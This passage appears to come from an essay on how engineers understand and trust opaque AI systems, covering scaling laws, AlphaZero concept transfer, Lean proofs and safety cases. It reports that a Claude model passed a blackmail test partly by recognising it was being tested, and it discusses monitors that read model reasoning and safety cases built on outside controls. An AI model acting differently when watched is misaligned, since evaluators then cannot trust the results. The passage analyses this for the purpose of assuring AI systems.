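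This is convincing about details of the code, but much more can be unknown about a trained network. Suppose doctors tend to put a ruler next to suspicious moles before they photograph them, and a network learns to detect rulers. Its predictions might be accurate, but the scientific evidence about moles wouldn't support them. To find out whether the evidence supports a network's predictions, researchers need to know which features the network uses. Sullivan has since written that it matters which higher-level features a model relies on, but not how it works internally in detail. With that qualification, her position is compatible with Creel's, since knowing those features is at least part of functional transparency.

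Sullivan has also defended her view in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to Michael Tamir and Elay Shech. She treats machine learning as a kind of scientific modelling, but acknowledges that it starts from data rather than a theory or hypothesis. This probably makes the link harder to establish, because nobody chose the parts of the network to represent anything in the world.

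Even if her argument is right, it doesn't settle whether engineers understand their own systems. A language model adding two numbers involves no link uncertainty, because everyone knows what a correct sum is, but people could still have no idea how the model computes it.

### Scaling laws compared with propeller tests

Engineers who use scaling laws have a real but limited kind of understanding. They can answer what-if questions in Woodward's sense. For example, they can predict that a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on enough data, will have about 0.84 times the loss. Propeller designers could use William Durand's charts to answer similar questions about pitch and blade width. In both cases, people measured small versions and used the results to plan large ones.

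The propeller designers had more reason to trust their predictions, though, because they knew why a small model could represent a large propeller with the same advance ratio. A full-size propeller with an advance ratio of 0.8 was within the range Durand had tested, even though it was much larger than his models. A language model with ten times as many parameters as any before it is outside the tested range, so engineers have to assume that the trend continues. Eric Michaud's theory of separate skills would give them a reason to expect this, but it is unproven for language in general.

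Propeller designers could also read thrust, the quantity they wanted, directly from the curves. Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but few customers care about loss, and engineers can't reliably work out from it which tasks a model will be able to do. Scaling laws are therefore the same sort of knowledge as the propeller data, but less secure and further from what people need to know. Propeller designers also had a roughly correct account of how propellers work.

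### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn what a system has discovered long after they have built it. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many close matches between human chess concepts and patterns inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

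They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal state. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it had considered. If z⁺ is the network's state at some point in the chosen line and z⁻ its state at the same point in the worse one, they required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strong throughout the better line. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Among the directions that satisfied this, they looked for one with as few non-zero numbers as possible.

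Most of the concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

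The grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
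|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn before retreating it to that square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king, and White would be losing without that advance.

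Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. Four people is a small sample, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped rule this out.

If the improvement is real, it looks like Lipton's understanding without explanation. The grandmasters could apply the ideas to new positions, although even the researchers found it hard to say what the examples of a concept had in common. But the grandmasters learned about chess, and their success reveals little about how AlphaZero's network recognises such a position or calculates the right move. Chess is also a favourable case for learning from a machine, because the rules are known and players can test an idea on the board.

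### What can stand in for an explanation

Engineers often have to decide whether to rely on a system before anyone can explain it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque simulation if it belongs to a process that reliably gives correct results. They count code checks, comparisons with measurements, agreement between different models, the record of earlier simulations, and expert judgement as evidence of reliability. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans, because any conclusion drawn from limited observations might be wrong. He sees no reason to demand full transparency only when scientists use AI.

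A record of success can justify a fairly precise claim about how often a system fails. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, and its failures are independent, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail up to 100,000 times a day.

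The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Thompson's circuit worked until he changed the temperature. Language models can also react to signs that they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed Anthropic's blackmail test partly because it reacted to such signs, and thousands more runs of the same test would not have revealed this.

*The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the Blog of the APA, reports Maya Krishnan's view that opacity doesn't matter if a system serves its purpose well. It also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when such a system fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong". Each is right about a different situation, since a track record may be a good enough reason to start using a system but is little help to someone who has to repair it.

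A machine-checked proof gives much stronger assurance about a much narrower claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whether or not anyone knows how the model found the proof. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

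Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people intended. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, because they include no negatives. Someone who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Readers can also follow every line of a valid proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

A proof of one result also doesn't make the model's next answer more trustworthy. To guarantee good behaviour in every case, as they can for sorting programs, engineers would first have to define it precisely for every situation. They can do this for sorting but not for marriage advice.

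When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can write a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long used safety cases. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first two types don't require explaining how the system works.

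A safety case can depend on many assumptions, which weakens it. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 per cent. People may also write a safety case to confirm what they already believe. Engineers could explain how the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft worked, and it had a safety case, but they still missed the danger before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that those who prepared the safety case had generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

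An assumption that was reasonable for one AI model may not hold for the next. For example, a developer might argue that monitors will catch dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning. That argument is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning is less informative. A safety case for Astra would therefore need other support, such as strict limits on what the model can access.
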